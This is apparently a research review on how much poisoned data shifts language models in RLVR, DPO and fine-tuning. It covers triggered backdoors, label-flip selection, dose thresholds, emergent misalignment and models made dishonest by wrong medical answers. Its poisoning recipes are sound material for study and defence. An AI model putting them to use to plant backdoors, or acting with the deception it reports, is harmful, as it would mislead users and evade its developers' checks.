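*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows when $J$ is positive, stops when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. If an attacker corrupted 5% of the answer keys so that right answers were marked wrong, $J$ would still be about 0.95.

Researchers disagree about how far this reassurance extends. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping up to 15% of verdicts, a whole group of answers at a time, lowered scores by less than 2 points. But those errors were redrawn on each pass, whereas a corrupted answer key stays wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to random flips for this reason and uses keys that are actually wrong. Its model lost 9.0 points on a set of mathematics problems when every key was one of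 the model's own mistakes. In either case, bad keys make a model worse at mathematics but do not obviously make it harmful.

Errors that the model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage in such experiments tracked the product of the extra reward from the flaw and how often the model hit it by chance at the start. These two factors play the same roles as $\Delta$ and $p_0$ for a poisoned reward model.

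The remaining route is to poison the prompts, which takes only a small dose. Guo and colleagues left the checker untouched and added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming (1.5% to 2.5%). Across five models and the three subjects, the attack success rate averaged 69%, compared with 15% for controls trained on clean data. The poisoned models' scores on the subjects themselves barely differed from the controls'. The result also changed little when the researchers varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed.

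That is four times the 50 examples that supervised fine-tuning needed for a similar effect in the same study, but about a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed. The two-step account may explain the smaller number, since the checker already gives out the reward that the attacker exploits and the poison does not have to retrain a reward model first. The attack's weakness is its trigger, a long set of instructions that Guo and colleagues concede is easier to detect than the short phrases that work in supervised fine-tuning.

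## How much poisoned preference data shifts a model trained with DPO?

DPO has no reward model, so the language model learns directly from the attacker's pairs. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned pairs were enough when they were carefully chosen and used a trigger, compared with about 100 examples in supervised fine-tuning. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO took about as much poisoned data as PPO, and without a trigger it took a quarter to a half of the data set.

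### What one flipped pair does

Take one preference pair, and write $d$ for the lead in implicit reward that the model currently gives the better answer:

$$d = \beta \log \frac{\rho(x,y_w)}{\rho(x,y_l)}.$$

Write $u = \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ for the direction in which the model's parameters must move to favour that answer over the other. Training on the honest pair pushes the parameters by an amount proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,u$. If an attacker has swapped the labels, the push is $-\beta\,\sigma(d)\,u$. The difference between the two is

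$$\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,u + \beta\,\sigma(d)\,u = \beta u,$$

because $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$ always add up to 1.

Flipping a pair's label therefore removes the original label's push on the model and adds one in the opposite direction. As the model learns from the unpoisoned pairs, the flipped label's push comes to account for most of the effect. An attacker who keeps the original pair and adds a mislabeled copy gains only the push from the wrong label.

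*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a theory of label flipping on this identity. The theory covers log-linear models, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. In these models, $u$ never changes, so an attacker can calculate the total shift from any set of flips before training begins. In a real language model, $u$ changes as the model learns, so the identity still holds at every step but no longer gives the total shift in advance.

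In the log-linear case, flips differ only in the length and direction of $u$. Flipping a pair of nearly identical answers does very little, and shifts that point in different directions partly cancel. If no single shift is longer than $B$, and no two have a cosine similarity above $\mu$, then $K$ flips can change the gradient by at most

$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 100 flips, the limit is $100B$ if they all point the same way, $33B$ if $\mu$ is 0.1, and $10B$ if they are at right angles to each other. This is why a well-chosen set of flips can have a much larger effect than a random one.

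A follow-up paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), shows that the length and direction of the shifts both matter. The researchers trained a small log-linear model on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers and flipped the labels on 48,000 of them, which they describe as a stress test. When they flipped the pairs with the longest shifts, the model's divergence from a clean-trained control was 0.155. Discarding the 48,000 longest-shift pairs before training cut this to 0.018. Discarding the same number helped much less against an attacker who chose flips that together pointed towards a target. The divergence fell from 0.130 to 0.118 in a comparison where the models trained with and without discarding were both also penalised for moving far from the reference model.

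### Selected pairs: a few hundred instead of 2,000

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested selecting which pairs to poison when attacking language models. They used the same 42,537 Anthropic pairs and the same attack as Rando and Tramèr, adding a trigger to the prompt and swapping the labels. In their best method, the attacker trains a model on clean data, calculates $d$ for every pair, and poisons the pairs with the largest $d$, which the clean model separates most confidently. A false label on such a pair conflicts sharply with what the model learns from the other pairs, so its effect on training stays close to its maximum.

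The table shows results for Llama-2 7B after five passes over the data. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 for answers to 200 prompts with the trigger. The reward gap is how much the trigger lowered the scores that a clean reward model gave the answers.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned count | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
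|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | About 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | About 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | About 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | About 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's rating, 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. Measured by reward gap, the selected pairs appear somewhat weaker. They also needed more than two passes to have this effect. After two passes, the rating for 212 selected pairs was only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random ones. Mistral 7B was more resistant at this dose, with a reward gap of 1.62 after five passes, but doubling the dose raised the gap to 4.57. A threshold of 200 to 400 selected pairs describes these results better than the 0.5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues emphasise.

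Choosing preference pairs by the direction of their gradients worked better than choosing them at random but worse than using the simple score. Spreading the selected pairs over different subjects made little difference.

Random poison became effective at about 4% to 5% under both DPO and PPO, so DPO is not obviously easier to poison in general. Pathmanathan and colleagues took their PPO figures from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves. Selecting which pairs to poison helped with DPO, while Rando and Tramèr found no consistent gain from it. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes the attacker's choice of pairs matter less. That is plausible, but the two selection results are not directly comparable, because Rando and Tramèr's figures describe how a reward model ranked answers and the DPO figures describe what a language model wrote.

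Selection also requires the attacker to see the whole data set and have a clean-trained copy of the victim model. A copy of a different model may be of little use, since the top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and Llama-2 7B shared almost none with either. Selected poison can also be easier to detect than random poison. In a Mistral run with 5% poison, the tenth of the data with the lowest loss contained about 60% of the selected poison. Filtering out low-loss data was ineffective against random poison.

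A low $\beta$ made poisoning more effective. The weight on an honest or false pair shrinks only as $d$ grows, and $d$ is $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio. For $d$ to reach 2, the probability ratio must grow to $e^{20}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only to $e^{4}$ when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a lower $\beta$ lets the same pair move the model further. Yang and colleagues observe that a lower $\beta$ also shrinks the shift from each flip, but this need not help the defender, because it shrinks the shift from each honest pair by the same factor.

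Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, poisoning a selected 25% of the pairs (roughly 10,600) had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50% (roughly 21,300). Pathmanathan and colleagues consider even 25% impractical for a real attacker.

### Correct labels, altered images

An attacker can adjust $u$ more finely with images than with text, because an image can change in thousands of imperceptible ways. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) used this to poison models that answer questions about pictures. Every prompt, answer and label in the poisoned pairs was correct. Jian and Yang altered only the images, so that training on a correct preference about one kind of picture would push the model towards a wrong answer about another.

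In one task, the poisoned pairs concerned green traffic lights, and the attacker wanted the model to call red lights green. With 2% poison, Qwen3-VL-2B called red lights green on 98.0% of unaltered test images, compared with 1.0% for a control trained on clean data. The poisoned model still described 97.2% of green lights correctly. Its score on VizWiz, a general test of visual question answering, was 37.8%, compared with 37.9% without the poison.

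Plain label flipping did about equally well, with a success rate of 98.5% on the same task, so hiding the poison in the images barely reduced the attack's effectiveness. Selecting which pairs to poison mattered less than altering the images, since randomly chosen pairs with altered images still reached 91.8%. When the goal was to make the model misname the colour of cars, 5% poison produced a success rate of only 66.5%. The attacker in these experiments had the weights of the model the victim later trained, though Jian and Yang also report some transfer between models.

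### PoisonBench: one dose, 22 models

For *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, for one pass over the same poisoned data. Most poisoning studies test two or three models. In both of the benchmark's attacks, the trigger is a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

The first attack, content injection, is meant to make the model mention a chosen term (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). A language model lightly edited the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs (about 4,800) to include the term. The second, alignment deterioration, is meant to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 3,098 pairs, 5% of the UltraFeedback collection. They chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in that respect but were about equally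 good overall, so that the swaps would be hard to notice. In the helpfulness attack, the two answers averaged 4.34 and 2.43 for helpfulness but 14.35 and 14.15 overall.

For content injection, let $f$ be the share of answers that mention the name. The benchmark defines

$$\text{attack success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealthiness} = 1 - \left|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\right|,$$

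where $f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a clean-trained control. For deterioration, a reward model's score $s$ for the targeted quality replaces the mention rate, and the attacker wants it to fall:

$$\text{attack success} = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \text{stealthiness} = 1 - \left|s_{\text{no trigger}} - s_{\text{clean}}\right|.$$

Subtracting the control's result is a strength of these measures. The results are therefore differences in percentage points, or in points on the reward model's scale, rather than attack success rates in the usual sense.

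Average success at content injection ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. It also varied widely within a single model. On Llama-2-7b, it was 95.9 points for Trump and 4.3 for Tesla. The deterioration attack had a far more uniform effect, with average losses between 13.1 and 33.5 points. A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to the other. Yi-1.5-9b almost entirely resisted injection but lost 26.9 points in the deterioration attack, more than most other models.

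How Fu and colleagues built the injected pairs probably explains some of this. Each pair compares an edited version of the better answer with the original worse one. The edited Tesla answers scored 59.5 on average on a reward model, compared with 60.6 for the unedited ones and 55.3 for the worse ones. Unlike with swapped labels, a model can therefore rank most of these poisoned pairs correctly by learning which answers are generally better, without learning anything about Tesla.

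The trigger explains more of the variation in success. With other triggers, success at injecting Tesla on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5.1 to 96.6 points at the same 3% dose. Three phrases that looked out of place in the conversation gave 85 to 97 points, while the everyday question used in the main experiments gave 5.6. Llama-3-8b's low score in the main results is therefore due more to that trigger than to the model. Yi-1.5-9b may be resistant for other reasons. Its mention rates for Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 points even after five training passes, though this test also used the everyday question.

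Stealthiness was above 98% for most models, but this is easier to achieve than it sounds. Only 56 of the 160,800 preferred answers mentioned Tesla before poisoning, and a model that went from mentioning it in 0.1% of ordinary answers to 2% would still score 98.1%. On Phi-2, the Tesla attack scored 1.3 points for success and 99.15% for stealthiness. The mention rate therefore changed by 0.85 points without the trigger, so most of this small effect did not depend on the trigger. On Llama-2-13b, the Starbucks attack visibly affected answers without the trigger, changing the mention rate by 16.2 points, compared with a success of 25.2 points.

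Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed. That is right for content injection but not for deterioration.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average success, injection | Average success, deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8.0, 29.2, 15.7, 31.0, 78.3, 54.0 | 16.3, 23.3, 27.4, 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 36.8, 81.9 | 24.5, 28.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 66.9, 12.0 | 20.2, 24.0 |
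| OLMo | 1, 7 | 9.7, 15.0 | 13.1, 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 10.6, 8.9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |

In all six families, the deterioration attack lowered the scores of the larger versions more. Bowen and colleagues found the same trend in supervised fine-tuning, except in Gemma-2, which follows it here. But the larger models may have lost more only because they started with higher scores.

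The backdoors also responded to triggers that were not in the training data. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues stated the current year in every prompt, using 2022 and 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 and 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For years not used in training, the score was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026, and 32 for 2027. The model had learned something close to "2024 or later", so an attacker doesn't have to anticipate every date on which the backdoor should work.

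### Other preference algorithms

Like DPO, several other methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues compared four of them with DPO by running the deterioration attack on Llama-2-7b, using Anthropic's data.

| Algorithm | Average attack success | Average stealthiness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5% |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4% |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7% |
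| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4% |

IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, was the most resistant to the poison when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, however, the poison affected IPO more than DPO, moving its helpfulness score 21 points away from its clean-trained control's, compared with 12 points for DPO.

The result for rDPO is more instructive because rDPO was designed to tolerate wrong labels. It assumes that a known share of labels is wrong at random and corrects for that. A backdoor's false labels are concentrated on prompts with the trigger, so a correction for random errors is unlikely to help much.

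### The dose curve

To relate dose to effect, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the rate at which models mentioned the chosen name. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, they obtained

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

At $r = 0.03$, this gives $\log f = -3.11$, or a mention rate of about 4.5%. The main experiment found 5.6 points at that dose. The other fits matched the main results less closely.

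| Model and name | Fitted curve | Predicted rate at 3% | Attack success at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | $93.94\,r - 7.22$ | 1.2% | 1.3 points |
| Phi-2, Trump | $58.04\,r - 5.68$ | 1.9% | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3-8b, Tesla | $143.37\,r - 7.41$ | 4.5% | 5.6 points |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | $182.83\,r - 4.85$ | 189% | 86.1 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | $153.99\,r - 7.36$ | 6.5% | 64.8 points |
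| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | $182.42\,r - 5.82$ | 71% | 82.9 points |

One of the predictions is impossible, and another is a tenth of the measured value.

The fitted curve is exponential in $r$. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the mention rate doubles with every additional 0.48 percentage points of poison. However, a footnote describes both axes of the accompanying plot as logarithmic, and a straight line on such a plot would be a power law, with $\log r$ in the equation instead of $r$. The two forms predict very different mention rates at low doses. The exponential equation gives a rate of 0.06% with no poison and only 0.25% with 1% poison, or about 1,600 pairs. It therefore implies nearly the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically.

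The curve also cannot be extended to higher doses. It passes 100% at a dose of 5.2%, just beyond the range tested, so any real curve must flatten before then. The exact solution of the DPO objective suggests how, because it makes the *odds* of a behaviour grow exponentially with its implicit reward. If that reward rose in proportion to the dose, a rare behaviour would at first spread almost exponentially and then level off in an S-shape. An exponential would then fit the low doses very well but fail at higher ones. The experiment also kept the size of the data set fixed, so the curve cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

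### What the theory requires

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many preference pairs an attacker must add to bring a model's trained parameters $\theta$ close to a target $\theta^\dagger$. They assume a very strong attacker, who knows everything about the training and can write a pair with any difference in features. The model is log-linear, and its training includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference model.

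If there is no clean data, the attacker needs about

$$m_0 = \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{0.278}$$

pairs, where 0.278 is the largest possible value of $z/(1+e^z)$. If there are $N$ clean pairs, which on their own would lead to parameters $\bar\theta$, the bounds on the number $m$ of added pairs become, leaving out rounding and the permitted error,

$$m_0 - N \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{(\beta N+\lambda)\,\|\theta^\dagger-\bar\theta\|\,\big(3\|\theta^\dagger\|+\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|\big)}{0.278}.$$

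Suppose that $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $N=1{,}000$, that $\bar\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ both lie near zero, and that the target is 10 units away. Then $m_0$ is about 360. The lower bound is −640, which rules out nothing, and the upper bound is about 109,000.

Only the upper bound in this result grows with $N$, and it gives an amount of poison that is certain to be enough. The result therefore does not prove that the attacker must add poison in proportion to the clean data, which is how Yang and colleagues read it in their work on attacks. Nika and colleagues also argue that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. Their argument relies on the same lower bound, so it is convincing only when the target is very distant or the data set is small.

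An attacker who can only flip existing labels faces a stricter limit. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the flips must cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target. No flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

$$K \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. Even an unlimited number may fail, because the available shifts might not add up to the right vector. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The researchers' own tests were tiny and had a solution built in. In one, their methods found the right 7 flips among 50 pairs, and the retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target.

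Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, showed how to achieve a given effect with fewer flipped labels. A reward model with $n$ fixed features learns only $n$ numbers from its training labels. If there are many more preference pairs than features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the set that requires the fewest flips. In simulations, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

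The reduction in flips was modest on real models. Kusaka and colleagues started from the RLHFPoison attack, which flips 5% of labels to make answers longer, and trained three models with DPO. On about 74,000 pairs, their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips. On 160,800 pairs, it removed 20% to 30%, but the attack also became weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. Even after a 30% cut, the larger data set still required about 5,600 of its 8,040 flips, more than the roughly 3,700 in the smaller set before any were removed.

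### Why the doses differ so much

The theory is compatible with both small and large doses, because $g^\dagger$ depends on how strongly the clean data resists the target.

In an attack without a trigger, all $N$ honest pairs train the model toward the same preference and away from the target. If the penalty is negligible, the required share of poisoned data can be calculated as for a reward model with swapped labels. Erasing the preference takes half of the data, which agrees with the 50% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed for random flips. Reversing it to a lead of −2 takes 88%. These shares don't depend on the size of the data set.

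Suppose the attacker can put a trigger into prompts, and the target differs from the clean model only in how it responds to that trigger. Clean pairs do not contain the trigger, so their pushes are the same at the target as at the clean model's optimum, where they cancel out. Only the penalty resists the attacker. The number of poisoned pairs needed therefore does not depend on $N$, and equals the $m_0$ that Nika and colleagues derived for an empty data set. In the example above, that is 360 pairs, whether there are a thousand clean pairs or a million.

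Real backdoors lie between these extremes. Clean data weakens them somewhat, especially when the trigger resembles ordinary text. This fits the *PoisonBench* finding that out-of-place triggers worked far better than an everyday question at the same dose.

The figure of 360 is not a prediction for language models, because they are not log-linear and DPO training usually limits how far the model moves by making few passes over the data, not by applying an explicit penalty. The argument still implies that a triggered attack on DPO should depend mainly on the number of poisoned pairs, and an untriggered one on their share. Neither Pathmanathan and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping the poisoned pairs fixed and adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning.

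## How much bad data shifts behaviour when there is no trigger?

A backdoor is hard to dilute because clean data rarely contains its trigger. A shift with no trigger is easier to dilute. If an attacker wants a model to give bad medical advice to everyone, every honest medical answer in the training set counteracts the poisoned examples. Testers can also find the shift by asking ordinary questions, though a capability test may not include the right ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but it would not expose a backdoor whose trigger was absent.

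For supervised fine-tuning, the effect of contradiction is easy to calculate. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples give a bad answer to some type of question, and $k$ clean examples give a good answer to the same type. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the bad answer with probability

$$p = \frac{m}{m+k}.$$

The rest of the data set does not appear in the formula. Suppose a data set of 10,000 examples contains 100 bad answers about vaccines. If the other 9,900 examples are all good answers about vaccines, $p$ is 1%. If only 100 of them are good answers about vaccines and the others cover different subjects, $p$ is 50%. The poisoned share of the whole data set is 1% in both cases, so it can be a poor guide to the effect. The formula assumes that training reaches this optimum and that the model keeps each subject separate, and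 neither assumption holds reliably for real models.

### Harmful fine-tuning, from 2023 to newer models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little data can undo safety training when all the data is harmful. They fine-tuned two chat models for five passes on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 330 new harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

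| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training Llama on the ten examples took five weight updates. Every example was poisoned at every dose, so these results do not show how mixing in clean data would change the effect.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the 100 harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and added harmful requests paired with safe answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 safe examples, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100. The formula predicts 50% for equal numbers of harmful and safe examples. The actual rate may have been lower because the model had already learned to refuse before this training.

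Qi and colleagues then added a trigger to the 100 harmful requests and again trained the model on them along with 100 refusals. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% on requests with the trigger and 4.2% on those without it. Because the model and doses were the same as before, this is an unusually direct comparison of poison with and without a trigger. The refusals removed about three quarters of the poison's effect when it had no trigger, but only about a third when it had one.

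Harmless data also weakened the models' safety, so the comparison with a clean-trained control matters here too. One pass over the Alpaca instructions raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (The starting rates differ from those in the table because each data set came with its own system prompt.)

Bowen and colleagues also tested newer OpenAI models, using data that was at most 2% poisoned. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also learned harmful behaviour, but OpenAI's moderation system detected it and disabled both models. After training on hostile answers about a politician, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum on the bias scale, and the moderation system blocked neither.

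An untriggered shift was easier to produce than a backdoor, since most of these models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor at the same doses. This seems to contradict the results of Qi and colleagues, but the clean data probably explains the difference. In the backdoor experiment, the clean examples were coding tasks like the poisoned ones, answered with safe code, whereas the book excerpts mixed with the hostile answers did not address questions about the politician. An untriggered shift can take little poisoned data on a subject that the clean data does not cover.

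### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured how much bad data it takes to shift a model's behaviour. The researchers first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code. They then trained models on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of wrong and correct answers, and asked each model 44 questions that might draw out misbehaviour. They counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

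GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the data (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500 examples), and the effect was mild. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated the data and to the models' tendency to answer in code, which their grader did not count as misaligned.

The bad data changed the model internally well before its answers became misaligned. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature responded most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. When 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, this feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.

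A similar experiment gave a much higher threshold. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. For finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. Insecure code had no effect on misalignment at any share they tested.

The disagreement over health advice may come partly from how the researchers tested their models. Ouyang, T and Jin always took the model's most probable answer. A model that would misbehave in 20% of randomly sampled answers can look perfectly aligned on this test. They also call the effect of 10–25% wrong answers insignificant in their results section, but report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at the same proportions in their discussion. Their descriptions of the alignment curves support the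 results section. In addition, they used the original GPT-4o to represent fully correct data, instead of a control fine-tuned on correct answers.

The content of the clean examples matters as much as their number. Dubiński and colleagues mixed helpful conversations with insecure code, and the conversations had much the same effect on GPT-4.1 as on GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions, even with 90% insecure code. But under the code-like prompt, the rate was 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%.

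In another of their experiments, the subject of the bad data became a trigger. The training set contained recipes, and only the fish recipes included a poisonous ingredient. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched the original model's. Betley and colleagues had reported a drop to 47.4% for a model that was misaligned on many subjects, so this test can detect a general shift but misses one that appears only on certain subjects. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen misbehaviour that depends on a cue while leaving answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

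### The same share can have different effects

Several papers from 2026 suggest that emergent misalignment has no universal threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote advice data as coding tasks and coding data as requests for advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell significantly in both cases. The paper also tested whether different kinds of bad data cause the same internal changes in a model. Removing the direction of change found in an insecure-code model made a model trained on bad medical data more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

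Individual examples also differ in how much they shift behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, to find the examples that increase misalignment most. An attacker who could choose these examples would presumably need fewer.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tracked models during training and found that, in most cases, misalignment rose as the loss on the bad data fell. This suggests that the effect depends on how thoroughly the model learns the bad examples as well as how many there are, and that more passes over the data could reduce the amount needed to shift behaviour.

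A low rate of misalignment can't be attributed to bad data without a control. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. A misalignment rate of a few per cent may therefore be due to strange training data, or to the model that judges the answers, rather than to harmful content.

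### Dishonesty from 1% wrong medical answers

Much smaller shares may be enough to make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical answers to about 10,000 general instructions. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. With about 100 wrong answers, or 1% of the number of instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than that of a control trained only on the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by about 8%.

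The evidence from their other test, DeceptionBench, is weaker. This test checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

| Wrong answers, relative to clean data | Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers | Qwen2.5-7B, deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | Not reported | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | Not reported |
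| 50% | 26.7% | Not reported |

Hu and colleagues put the threshold at about 30% wrong answers for Llama and 2% for Qwen. But the percentages suggest that the test had about 180 questions, so the rise at the threshold is about nine answers for Llama and seven for Qwen. Either rise could be due to chance. Qwen's rate rose steadily, which is more convincing than any single step, but Llama's fell back when the share of wrong answers increased to 50%.

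A developer would not have noticed the problem from capability tests. With 20% wrong answers in its training data, Llama scored 69.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its control scored 69.8% and 77.4%. Qwen scored slightly above its control on both tests. Qwen's largest drop was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where it fell from 31.3% to 28.8%.

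The researchers also simulated people talking to a therapy chatbot and varied the share who held biased views. They trained Llama on the conversations that these users rated highest, though the users wrote none of the chatbot's answers. The share of deceptive answers was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when a tenth were biased, 28.8% at a fifth, 33.5% at half and 36.5% when all were. The overall trend is upward, but a tenth may not be enough to matter, since the rate was lower at a fifth.

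### False facts in medicine

In the best-known experiment on medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues (2025) poisoned a far smaller share of the pretraining data, 0.001% of tokens, according to the review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports.

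A poisoned share of 0.001% does not carry over from pretraining data to alignment data. It amounts to a million tokens in a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, enough for many articles, but only a tenth of one example in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples.

NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, describes the attack as selective poisoning of particular medical topics. Such a small share can work because most of the text in a pretraining set has nothing to do with those topics and so does not contradict the misinformation. In the formula above, $k$ is small even though the data set is enormous. The same reason probably does apply to alignment, since alignment data may also contain only a few examples about a given drug or disease, or none. But pretraining data usually includes correct information about the subject, which the false answers would have to override. Alber and colleagues'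 result does not show how many false answers that would take.

Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of how much behaviour shifts when the training data also includes clean answers on the same subject. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 patient notes with varying shares of harmful recommendations. These were to avoid a COVID-19 vaccine, take a dangerous drug combination or have unnecessary tests. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine to 99.5% of test patients after clean training and to 20.4% after poisoned training.

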